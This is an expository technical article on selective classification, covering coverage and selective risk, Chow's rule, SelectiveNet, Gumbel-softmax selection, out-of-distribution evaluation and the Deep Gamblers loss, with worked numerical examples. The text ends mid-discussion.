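# Learned abstention: selection heads and calibrators, and their training on held-out and out-of-distribution data

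## When a model should answer: coverage, risk and unfamiliar inputs

Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, is the study of machine learning models that may decline to answer. An ordinary classifier returns a label for every input, including blurred, ambiguous or irrelevant ones. A selective classifier either returns a label or abstains, and its operators can pass the inputs it abstains on to a human expert or to a slower, more expensive model.

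The idea goes back to Chow (1957), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, which considered machines that read worn or badly printed characters. Chow assigned weights to the consequences of each decision and derived the reading rule with the lowest expected loss. This derivation took the relevant probabilities as given, but a neural network only estimates them, and its estimates tend to be least reliable on inputs unlike its training data. Many researchers therefore use examples to learn a rule for when to abstain. How well such a rule works on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on whether training on one kind improves its decisions on another.

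### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

The usual vocabulary comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The classifier f assigns a label to each input x. The selection function g takes the value 1 where the model answers and 0 where it abstains (in the most general version g is a probability of answering). Two quantities describe the pair:

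coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here E is the average over the distribution of inputs x and their correct labels y, and ℓ is the loss. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, as is common, selective risk is the error rate on the inputs that the model answers. Coverage and selective risk depend on the distribution as well as the model, so the same pair (f, g) can have quite different coverage and risk on scans from the hospital that supplied its training data than on scans from elsewhere.

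El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the trade-off between coverage and selective risk. At full coverage, selective risk is the ordinary error rate. At the other extreme, the risk must be zero with certainty. A model can achieve this by refusing every input, so the question is how much coverage is possible without errors. For problems without label noise, they proposed keeping every candidate classifier that fits the training sample perfectly and answering only where all of these agree. With a finite set of candidates, the share of refused inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. For linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, some distributions force any zero-error rule to refuse everything. The method makes no errors even on inputs from other distributions, provided that the same true rule labels them, but its coverage guarantee applies only to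 inputs from the training distribution.

Deep networks have no convenient set of candidates to poll, so practical systems use a confidence score instead. The model answers when the score reaches a threshold and abstains below it. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) interpret the area under this curve as the expected selective risk when the required coverage is chosen uniformly at random. A smaller area is better, but the average includes coverages that no one would use in practice, so many papers also report the coverage that a system reaches at a fixed accuracy.

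### Three aims and one rule

A developer can fix the coverage and minimise the risk. For instance, a clinic whose staff can review 20% of its scans needs a model that answers the other 80% with as few errors as possible. Alternatively, the developer can fix a permitted risk, say a 2% error rate, and maximise coverage within that limit. Chow's main formulation instead assigns a penalty to abstaining, although the 1957 paper also mentions minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate.

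Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention ε. The expected loss from answering is then the probability of error, so the model minimizes its expected loss by answering when that probability is below ε and abstaining when it is above. This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes and an abstention loss of 0.2. The model returns the positive label when the probability of the positive class exceeds 0.8, returns the negative label when it falls below 0.2, and abstains in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision.

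Franc and colleagues proved that the three aims lead to the same form of rule. The classifier answers inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold, abstains on those above it and, if necessary, answers a fixed fraction of those exactly on it. This is plausible because, if a selection function answers some inputs while refusing an equal share of safer ones, swapping the two groups lowers the risk without changing coverage. Only the threshold depends on the aim, and it can differ more than one might expect.

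Suppose a classifier's inputs fall into three groups that make up 50%, 20% and 30% of the total, with error rates of 1%, 10% and 40%. Under Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.05, the classifier answers only the safest group. Under the optimal rule for a permitted selective risk of 5%, it answers the two safer groups, whose combined error rate is 3.6%, and about a tenth of the riskiest group. It can include those risky inputs because the 5% limit applies to the average error rate over all answered inputs.

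All of this assumes that the error probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. In practice, however, a developer does not need the probabilities themselves. Any score that ranks inputs by their expected loss is enough to build the optimal rule, and Franc and colleagues' result holds for any fixed classifier, however imperfect.

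### Softmax response as the baseline

Most neural classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into one positive number per class, with all the numbers summing to 1. Softmax response is the largest of these numbers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gave it that name; other papers call it MaxProb or maximum softmax probability. It requires no further training or extra computation, and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most popular way to derive confidence from a classifier's own scores.

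Abstention also works rather well on familiar data. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network to 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the network answered 96.0% of the test images, 4.9% of its answers were wrong. The error rate fell to 1.5% at 84.7% coverage and 0.9% at 78.6%. Refusing about a fifth of the images removed most of the errors. However, Geifman and El-Yaniv set the thresholds on some images and tested them on others from the same collection, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on unfamiliar inputs.

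A learned rejector is worth using only if it improves on this baseline. In an early example, Garris and Wilson's *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* compared a threshold on the winning output with a second network that accepted or rejected the first network's classifications. Modern versions include SelectiveNet, which trains the selection function inside the classifier, and calibrators, which are separate models that predict whether an already trained model's answer is correct.

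### Ten inputs in order of confidence

A small invented example shows how much the order matters. A classifier labels ten inputs, of which it gets seven right.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

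At 100% coverage the selective risk is 3/10, or 30%. At 80% coverage the model drops the last two inputs and makes two errors in eight answers, which is 25%. At 50% coverage it makes one error in five, or 20%.

Swapping the confidence values of the inputs at ranks 4 and 9 puts all three errors in the bottom three ranks without changing the classifier or any of its ten answers.

| Coverage | Risk before the swap | Risk after the swap |
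|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |

Averaging the risk over all ten coverage levels approximates the area under the curve. The swap cuts this average from 0.153 to 0.065, and no further reordering can lower it. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give the general limit in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. A classifier with overall accuracy a can at best reach perfect selective accuracy at coverages up to a, and a selective accuracy of a/c at any higher coverage c. Here the overall accuracy is 0.7, so the limit at a coverage of 0.8 is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, which matches the risk of 12.5% in the table.

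Even the perfect order leaves an area of 0.065, because the classifier still makes three errors. The raw area therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score sorts its answers. Subtracting the area under the best possible curve leaves the part due to sorting, which was 0.088 before the swap and zero after it. Separating the two matters whenever a new method changes both the classifier and the score.

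### Ranking and calibration

Ranking concerns whether right answers score above wrong ones, while calibration concerns whether confidence matches the fraction of answers that are correct. In a perfectly calibrated model, 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other value.

A model can be well calibrated without ranking its inputs well, and vice versa. In the example, the swap made the ranking perfect, but the classifier is still overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.70. A classifier that is right on 70% of its inputs and gives every one a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which inputs to refuse. Rabanser and Papernot point out that a calibration method applied after training doesn't change which inputs are answered at each coverage, or the selective risk, if it preserves the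 order of the scores. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, can reorder inputs slightly, so its gains are small.

Calibration can largely be ignored when choosing what to refuse if all the data comes from a single source, but not if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are mixed. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD questions and questions from other datasets. Among answers with a softmax response of 0.6, about 80% were correct for SQuAD questions and about 45% for the others. With any threshold below 0.6, the model gives both groups of answers. With a threshold just above 0.6, it refuses SQuAD questions that it would mostly get right, but may still answer questions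 from other datasets that have slightly higher scores and are less likely to be answered correctly.

Even if the score ranked the questions within each dataset perfectly, the merged ranking would still be poor, because the same score corresponds to different accuracies in the two datasets. If a confidence of 0.6 meant 60% correct in both, and likewise for other values, the merged ranking would follow the chance of a correct answer. Calibration on the mixture as a whole is not enough. If questions from the two datasets were equally common at a score of 0.6, overall accuracy there would be 62.5%, which is close to perfect calibration even though the datasets' accuracies differ by 35 points. Selection needs each score to correspond to the same accuracy in both datasets, and a rejector can achieve this only if it has some way to tell them apart.

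### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

The main model's training data come from the source distribution. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution, a label that covers two different situations.

A model can answer some unfamiliar inputs correctly. Kamath and colleagues' model answered 81% of questions correctly on SQuAD, 48% on TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions), between 40% and 45% on three further datasets, and 18% on SearchQA. Refusing every unfamiliar input would therefore lose many correct answers. In an even mixture of SQuAD and TriviaQA, a perfect selector could answer about 65% of the questions without an error, but only about 40% if it also refused every TriviaQA question. This unfamiliarity is often covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Covariate shift can still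 damage the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot found that the risk-coverage trade-off moved further from the best possible one as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely.

Other foreign inputs have no correct answer among the model's classes. If a classifier of handwritten digits receives a photograph of a dog, any digit it returns is wrong. The model should abstain on such inputs simply because they are foreign, so an outlier detector, which separates foreign inputs from familiar ones regardless of whether the model would be right, does what the developer wants. The same detector is too crude for a TriviaQA question, which the model may answer correctly even though the question is foreign. The two situations can also conflict in training, because a rejector that learns to refuse whatever looks foreign will discard correct answers.

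Whether a question can be answered is also separate from whether it looks unfamiliar. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that closely resemble answerable ones but that the accompanying passage cannot answer. Low confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were. When Kamath and colleagues used their original model's softmax response to pick them out, they scored 53.1% on the combined task, against 48.9% for a baseline that always made the most common prediction.

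### Four pools of data

Any claim about a rejector on unfamiliar inputs depends on which data its developer used, and when. Four pools need to stay distinct.

| Pool | Fit the main model | Fit the rejector | Set the threshold | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (source) | yes | yes, for a rejector trained jointly with the model | no | no |
| Held-out data (source) | no | yes, for a calibrator | yes, from a portion kept aside | no |
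| Known out-of-distribution data | optional | optional | optional | no |
| Unknown out-of-distribution data | no | no | no | yes |

Training data are the labelled source examples used to fit the main model. Held-out data are labelled source examples that the main model never trained on. Developers use them to estimate how often the model errs on fresh inputs, because its error rate on its own training examples would be too low. They also use held-out data to set the threshold. Pugnana and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the threshold for a target coverage of 80% is the 20th percentile of the confidence scores on a held-out set. A developer who fits a calibrator on held-out data should reserve a separate portion for setting the threshold, because a rejector's scores can also be too optimistic on the examples used to fit it.

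Known out-of-distribution data come from outside the source distribution but are available during development, perhaps because the developer could foresee some of what users would send. The developer may use them to train the main model, the rejector, or both. Unknown out-of-distribution data come from a third distribution and appear only in the final test, normally mixed with source examples not used earlier.

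Kamath and colleagues tried this arrangement with a main model trained on SQuAD. They gave the calibrator 2,000 further SQuAD examples and 2,000 examples from one out-of-distribution dataset, using a fifth of each to tune its settings. They then tested the whole system on 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from a different out-of-distribution dataset. With five out-of-distribution datasets, there are twenty ways to choose one for the calibrator and another for testing.

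The rule in the last row of the table is the easiest to break without noticing. A developer who compares several rejectors on the unknown data and keeps the best one has used those data for development, even if none of their labels were used in training. The data then count as known, and a valid test needs a distribution that the developer has not yet examined.

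## A selection head trained together with the classifier

SelectiveNet is a neural network that learns a classifier and a selection function together from the same labelled training data. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) proposed it as an alternative to thresholding the softmax response of a trained network. They argue that an ordinary network learns to answer every input, including those the system will later refuse. They compare this to studying for an exam with ten questions, one per topic, of which students must choose five. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who has to study all ten. Geifman and El-Yaniv trace the idea of learning a predictor and a selection function jointly to Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016).

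### One body and three heads

The lower layers of the network, called the main body, turn each input into features that three output heads use. For images, Geifman and El-Yaniv used a version of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, whose last shared layer produces 512 features.

The prediction head, f, ends in a softmax and returns a label, as an ordinary classifier does. The selection head, g, has one hidden layer of 512 units and a single output unit with a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The auxiliary head, h, has the same form as the prediction head and learns the same task, but the developer removes it after training.

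At inference, the network computes f(x) and g(x) in a single pass. It returns the predicted label if g(x) exceeds 0.5 and abstains otherwise. The selection head takes the features as input, not the class probabilities, so it can reject an input whose top class has a probability of 0.99 or accept one at 0.4.

### The training loss

The developer first chooses a target coverage c. Let ℓᵢ be the prediction head's loss on training example i, and gᵢ the selection head's output for it. For classification, ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy, which is close to zero when the network gives the right label a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. The coverage and selective risk defined earlier become averages over the m training examples:

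φ = (1/m) Σ gᵢ

r = Σ ℓᵢgᵢ / Σ gᵢ

The selective loss adds a penalty for falling short of the target coverage:

L_sel = r + λ · max(0, c − φ)²

The auxiliary head has an ordinary loss, averaged over all the examples with no weights:

L_aux = (1/m) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The network minimises a mixture of the two:

L = α · L_sel + (1 − α) · L_aux

Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ = 32, which they found large enough to maintain the coverage throughout training, and α = 0.5, which they did not tune. The penalty is zero when coverage is at or above the target and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall. At λ = 32, a shortfall of one percentage point adds 0.0032 to the loss, and a shortfall of ten points adds 0.32.

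### Which examples the head learns to refuse

The gradient of the loss with respect to gᵢ shows what the selection head learns. Leaving the penalty aside for now, the quotient rule gives:

∂r/∂gᵢ = (ℓᵢ · Σg − Σℓg) / (Σg)² = (ℓᵢ − r) / Σg

Training raises gᵢ when an example's loss is below the current selective risk, because the gradient is then negative, and lowers gᵢ when the loss is above it. The head therefore learns to drop examples with a higher loss than the current average.

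But dropping a bad example lowers the average loss, so examples that were better than average may now be worse. For instance, four examples with fixed losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0 have an average loss of 0.675. Dropping the last one lowers the average to about 0.23, which makes the example with a loss of 0.4 worse than average.

| Losses of the examples kept | Coverage | Selective risk | Losses above the risk |
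|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2.0 | 100% | 0.675 | 2.0 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 75% | 0.233 | 0.4 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 50% | 0.150 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.100 | none |

Without a penalty, the network keeps dropping examples until only the easiest is left. With a target coverage of 0.75, dropping the example with a loss of 2.0 incurs no penalty. Dropping the next one, with a loss of 0.4, would lower the risk by 0.083 but add a penalty of 32 × 0.25², or 2, so the network keeps it almost fully. The total loss is lowest when that example has a selection value of 0.986, which puts coverage at 74.65%, slightly below the target. With λ = 1 instead of 32, the penalty would be only 0.0625, less than the 0.083 reduction in risk, and coverage would settle at 50%.

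When coverage is below the target, the penalty contributes −2λ(c − φ)/m to the gradient of every gᵢ. Adding this to the gradient of the risk shows that gᵢ rises when

ℓᵢ < r + 2λφ(c − φ)

and falls when ℓᵢ is above that value. At the balance point, then, the cut-off is no longer the average loss but the loss level that produces roughly the chosen coverage. The head can't set a separate value for each example, because it computes all of them from the features with the same weights. Inputs with similar features get similar values, and the head in effect learns whether the expected loss, given the features, is above or below the cut-off. That is the form of the optimal rule described earlier, provided that the losses in training are a good guide to losses on new inputs.

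The derivation also depends on dividing the risk by the sum of the selection values. Without the division, the gradient of the risk term is ℓᵢ/m, which is never negative, so it pushes every selection value down and only the penalty keeps the network from always abstaining. justincosentino's (2020) PyTorch implementation, *Selective loss function from SelectiveNet*, omits the division, so anyone who reuses it will train with a somewhat different objective.

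### When the training losses are all small

Large networks often fit their training examples almost perfectly. In *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this undermines SelectiveNet. As training accuracy approaches 100%, the network memorises even the examples it would have got wrong had they been new. Their loss is therefore low, and the selection head no longer learns to refuse similar examples.

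Their results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, are consistent with this. When SelectiveNet used its selection head to choose which images to answer, its error rate was 22.1% at full coverage and 10.4% at 50% coverage. At 10% coverage the error rate was still 9.0%, so the head could hardly tell which of the images it ranked highly were most likely to be classified correctly. The pattern didn't hold on Stanford Cars, where the task is to identify car models, and the error rate fell from 15.5% at 50% coverage to 6.0% at 10%. Mishra and colleagues didn't vary training accuracy on its own, so memorisation is a plausible explanation but hasn't been established.

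Their remedy adds a loss term that pulls g(x) towards the softmax response, or a power of it. On CIFAR-100 this reduced the error rate at 50% coverage to 4.0%. But the added term trains the selection head to imitate the baseline it was meant to replace, so the head may be unnecessary.

### Why training needs the auxiliary head

The selective loss also changes what the classifier learns. In the prediction head's gradient, example i has weight gᵢ/Σg, so an example with a selection value near zero has almost no influence. This can create a feedback loop. Early in training, before the network has useful features, some examples have higher losses than others for fairly arbitrary reasons. The selection head gives these high-loss examples lower values, so the prediction head learns less from them and their losses stay high. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that without the auxiliary head, the network would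 settle on a fraction c of the training set too early and overfit to the wrong subset.

The auxiliary head prevents this by training on every example, including refused ones. Suppose α is 0.5, coverage is 70% and every selection value is 0 or 1. An answered example then has a weight of 0.5/(0.7m) through the prediction head and 0.5/m through the auxiliary head, while a refused example has only the 0.5/m. Answered examples have about 2.4 times as much weight in training the main body, but refused ones still help shape its features. If the network later learns to classify a refused kind of image well, the selection head can start accepting it.

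Geifman and El-Yaniv support this explanation by remarking that a very small α leads to poor selective risk. But a small α shrinks the selective loss so that the auxiliary loss dominates, which is the opposite of removing the auxiliary head. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) provides better evidence by adapting the design to regression. Its network either abstains or returns an estimate with an interval around it. Removing the auxiliary heads made the results worse on 14 of 18 datasets, though the median drop in performance was only 2.0%.

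They also tested the effect of joint training by fitting a selection head to an already trained network whose body they kept fixed. This was worse on 15 of 18 datasets, by a median of 5.6% and in one case by 54%. Letting the selection head shape the features therefore seems to matter more than the auxiliary head does, at least on these 18 datasets, which were all tables of numerical data.

### The experiments of 2019

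Geifman and El-Yaniv compared SelectiveNet with the softmax response of an ordinary network that had the same VGG-16 body, using CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of digits in house numbers) and a set of cat and dog photographs. The table gives each system's error rate, in per cent, on the images it answered, with SelectiveNet first and softmax response second.

| Coverage | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Cats vs. Dogs |
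|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.16 / 4.55 | 1.40 / 1.39 | 1.62 / 1.91 |
| 90% | 2.43 / 2.89 | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 1.10 |
| 85% | 1.43 / 1.78 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.86 / 1.05 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.35 / 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.32 / 0.42 | – | – |

SelectiveNet had a lower error rate than softmax response in every comparison except SVHN at 95% coverage, where the two were indistinguishable. The gains look large in relative terms but involve few images. On CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, SelectiveNet made about 69 errors at 80% coverage and softmax response made about 84. At 70% coverage, they made about 22 and 29. On Cats vs. Dogs at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet made about 14 errors in 4,000 answers, and softmax response made 27. The comparison also involves two separately trained networks, so it can't show whether SelectiveNet made fewer errors because it was better at choosing which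 images to refuse or because it was a better classifier.

The regression test used 1,030 samples of concrete, and the network had to predict their compressive strength from their ingredients and age. A regression network has no softmax, so Geifman and El-Yaniv compared SelectiveNet with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random units switched off and treats variation in its outputs as uncertainty. At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's mean squared error was 30.5, against 35.5 for Monte Carlo dropout. At 50% coverage, it was 26.8 against 28.9. SelectiveNet's error was 7% to 17% lower at coverages of 80% and below. The paper's text gives the improvement as 27% to 30%, but those figures match the errors themselves, not the differences. SelectiveNet was also much faster because it needed one pass per input, while Monte Carlo dropout used 200.

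These regression results depended heavily on how the network was trained. In *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks*, Salem, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) trained SelectiveNet on the same concrete data but lowered the learning rate in stages. Its error at 50% coverage was 14.4, about half the original figure, although they used their own split of the data. The change in training schedule may have reduced the error by far more than the original gap between SelectiveNet and the method it was compared with.

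### One network for each coverage

Because the target coverage c is part of the loss, a SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage has different weights from one trained for 90%, and its prediction head has specialised in a different part of the data. A full risk-coverage curve therefore requires, in principle, training a new network for every point, whereas softmax response gives the whole curve from one network.

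Training a separate model for each target coverage takes a lot of computation. Rubi and Katz trained ten models per dataset to cover acceptance rates from 30% to 95%. Pugnana and colleagues tested seven target coverages but tuned methods such as SelectiveNet at only three of them to save computation, since tuning took more than 15 days on some of the larger datasets.

Moving the threshold on g(x) lets a network trained for one coverage reach another. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried every combination of five training coverages and the same five coverages in use on CIFAR-10. Each row below except the last is a network trained for a given coverage, and each column is the coverage at which they used it. The last row, from their main comparison, gives the error rates for softmax response.

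| Target in training | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 2.65 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.47 | 2.63 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1.42 | 2.40 |
| 85% | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.43 | 2.47 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 2.43 |
| Softmax response | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 2.89 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that the network trained for a given coverage was always close to the best at that coverage, but it was the outright best at only one of the five coverages, 75%. The network trained for 90% had the lowest error rates at both 80% and 85%. SelectiveNet beat softmax response in 24 of the 25 combinations of training target and coverage used, and the exception was the network trained for 90% and used at 70%. So most of SelectiveNet's advantage here can't come from matching the training target to the intended coverage.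 For CIFAR-10, one network with an adjustable threshold would have been nearly as good as five.

A developer may also not know which coverage to aim for. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant by Ye and colleagues that learns the target coverage C and adds a term λ_C(1 − C) to the selective loss. For any actual coverage φ, this loss is lowest when C = φ + λ_C/(2λ). Substituting that value turns the two coverage terms into λ_C(1 − φ) plus a constant, which amounts to a fixed penalty for each refused input. The developer then chooses the penalty instead of the coverage, much as in Chow's formulation.

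### Soft values in training, hard decisions in use

A selection function that outputs only 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, because a small change in the parameters usually changes no decisions. SelectiveNet instead trains with values between 0 and 1, so during training the network gives some examples less weight than others rather than abstaining.

The coverage computed in the loss can differ from the coverage in use. Suppose the selection head gives each of 1,000 images a value of 0.7. The coverage in the loss is then 70%, so a target of 70% gives no penalty. Since all the weights are equal, the selective risk is the average loss over all the images. But each value is above the threshold of 0.5, so in use the network would answer all 1,000 images. The gradient pushes values down for images with high losses and up for those with low losses, but the values won't necessarily all end up close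 to 0 or 1.

SelectiveNet missed its target coverage on CIFAR-10 test images. With the threshold at 0.5, a network trained for 70% coverage answered 77.3% of the images, and one trained for 95% answered 91.0%. Two possible causes are the selection head's soft values and the difference between training and test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected the coverage by resetting the threshold on unlabelled held-out images. This puts the right number of inputs above the threshold but doesn't change what the network learned from fractionally weighted examples.

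Salem and colleagues addressed that mismatch by having the network make real decisions during training. In their version, g is the probability of answering, and the network randomly decides whether to answer or abstain on each training example. It adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each of log g and log(1 − g), then answers if the first total is larger, which happens with probability exactly g.

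Picking the larger total still has no useful gradient, so the network does this only in the forward pass, which computes the loss. The backward pass, which computes gradients, replaces the choice with a softmax over the two totals divided by a temperature τ. For example, suppose g is 0.7 and the random numbers favour abstaining by 0.5. The total for answering is still larger by 0.35, so the network decides to answer. The softmax gives answering a value of 0.503 at τ = 30, 0.59 at τ = 1 and 0.97 at τ = 0.1. Lower temperatures bring the softmax closer to the actual decision.

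Salem and colleagues started at a temperature of 30 on the concrete data and multiplied it by 0.985 every five epochs (passes through the training set), which brings it to about 2.7 after 800 epochs. The gradients therefore remained quite soft to the end, even though the decisions were hard. At test time, the network made no random draw and answered the inputs with the highest values of g.

The change helped more in regression than in classification. At 50% coverage, the mean squared error on the concrete data was 11.2, against 14.4 for SelectiveNet, but both methods' results varied by more than 2 between runs. The difference was clearer on California Housing, where the average error in predicting a district's median house value was $32,200 at 50% coverage, against $37,800 for SelectiveNet. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy at 90% coverage rose from 88.7% to 89.8%,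 but the two methods were level at 60% and 50%. The mismatch between soft and hard selection is therefore real but seems to be a minor weakness for image classifiers.

### Inputs from outside the source distribution

With any of these changes, the selection head still learns only from source data. The selective risk, the coverage in the penalty and the auxiliary loss in SelectiveNet are all averages over source examples, so two selection heads that agree on all source inputs have the same loss, even if they disagree everywhere else. For example, if the classifier is trained on handwritten digits, two heads that agree on every digit would have the same loss even if one refused every photograph of a dog and the other accepted them all.

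The output on a foreign input then depends on how the head extrapolates. Its last unit adds up weighted inputs and applies the sigmoid. If the sum is 2 for a typical digit that the network answers, the selection value is 0.88. A foreign image that activates the same units three times as strongly would have a sum of 6 (ignoring any constant term) and a selection value of 0.998, so the network would accept it with a higher value than the typical digit. If the image instead activated units with negative weights, the value could be close to zero.

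The features can also be a problem. If the main body gives a foreign image the same features as an easy digit, the image gets the same label and selection value, and no head that reads those features could tell the two apart. Training leads the body to represent whatever helps classify source inputs or predict their losses, which may not include what makes an input foreign. Under covariate shift, the classifier may often be wrong on inputs whose features went with a low loss on source data, and the head will still accept them.

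Geifman and El-Yaniv made a two-dimensional map of the features of CIFAR-10 images in a SelectiveNet network trained for 70% coverage. Most of the refused images lay in a central cluster of mixed classes, whereas in an ordinary network the refused images stayed in fairly distinct class clusters. They suggest that SelectiveNet saves capacity by not separating classes among the inputs it refuses. Out-of-distribution images that landed in the central cluster would probably be refused too, but the map contained only CIFAR-10 images.

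The original experiments don't show how well a selection head works on out-of-distribution data, because in all four datasets the training and test examples came from the same collection. Pugnana and colleagues described their 2024 benchmark as the first to test how selective classification methods perform when the inputs shift. Salem and colleagues list out-of-distribution detection as a separate component that a larger system may need alongside a selective network.

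Rubi and Katz came closer to testing unfamiliar inputs, using a regression model whose selection heads follow SelectiveNet's design. For each dataset, they found the input variable that best tracked the model's errors and treated the fifth of test examples with the highest values of that variable as if they came from a shifted distribution. With the threshold set for 70% coverage, the learned heads raised the abstention rate on this group by a median of 19 percentage points, compared with only 5 when the model abstained on wide predicted intervals. But Rubi and Katz acknowledge that using the errors to choose the group weakens the evidence. They also split nearly all of the datasets at random, so the heads had already learned from the losses on the same kinds of examples in the training data.

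## Whether the selection head or the better classifier does the work

The main alternative to a selection head is an abstention class, an extra output for "do not answer" beside the ordinary classes. A ten-class classifier then has eleven outputs, whose softmax probabilities sum to 1. The model abstains when the probability of the extra class exceeds a threshold. Changing the threshold lets a single network reach any coverage, whereas SelectiveNet in principle needs a new network for each coverage level.

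No training example has the label "abstain", so the loss has to train the network to use the extra abstention class without labeled examples. Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training do this in different ways, and both beat softmax response in their original experiments. Later experiments suggest that the abstention class contributed little to these improvements.

### Deep Gamblers and the payoff for abstaining

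Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as betting on a horse race. A gambler divides one unit of money among m horses, one for each class, and may keep some in reserve. Each unit staked on the winner pays o, reserved money keeps its value, and all other stakes are lost. If the network gives the correct class a probability p_y and abstention a probability p_a, the gambler finishes with o·p_y + p_a. Liu and colleagues train the network to maximise the logarithm of this amount, which is equivalent to minimising

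L = −log(p_y + p_a/o)

because the two differ only in sign and by the constant log o. When p_a is zero, this is the ordinary cross-entropy.

The payoff o should lie between 1 and m. Below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the best strategy is to reserve everything. Above m, backing every horse equally guarantees a profit, so there is no reason to keep a reserve. Within this range, a lower payoff makes abstaining more attractive.

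The table shows two invented examples with o = 2.2, the value used for Liu and colleagues' best single model on CIFAR-10. The last two rows show how strongly each loss pushes up the raw output for the correct class.

| | Easy image | Hard image |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class, p_y | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probability of abstention, p_a | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| p_y + p_a/o | 0.964 | 0.373 |
| Deep Gamblers loss | 0.037 | 0.987 |
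| Cross-entropy, −log p_y | 0.051 | 2.303 |
| Push from Deep Gamblers | 0.036 | 0.168 |
| Push from cross-entropy | 0.050 | 0.900 |

Abstaining cuts the loss on the hard image by more than half, and putting all the probability on abstention would reduce it further, to log 2.2, or 0.79. The gradient from the hard image is also less than a fifth as large as it would be under cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues believe that this led their networks to learn more from images they were sure about and less from the rest, which would explain why many of them were more accurate than ordinary networks even at full coverage.

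The incentive to abstain can be too strong early in training. An untrained network can't distinguish ten classes, so it does best by abstaining on every input. On CIFAR-10, networks with payoffs below 6.3 got stuck doing this, and Liu and colleagues had to train them with cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs.

### What an ideal abstention score would add

Liu and colleagues point out that the best reserve can be calculated from the class probabilities alone, without training a network. If the most likely class has a true probability p and the rest is spread thinly over the other classes, the best strategy is to stake (op − 1)/(o − 1) on the top class and reserve the remainder. With o = 2.2, the reserve is 0.09 when p is 0.95, 0.37 when p is 0.8 and 0.92 when p is 0.5. The reserve falls as p rises, so ranking these inputs from lowest to highest reserve gives the same order as ranking them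 from highest to lowest p.

The abstention score can rank inputs wrongly when two classes are both likely. If their probabilities are 0.50 and 0.48, the best strategy is to stake 0.40 and 0.38 on them and reserve only 0.22, because betting on both is profitable at a payoff of 2.2. The score would then rank this input, which has about a 50% chance of a correct answer, as safer than one with an 80% chance.

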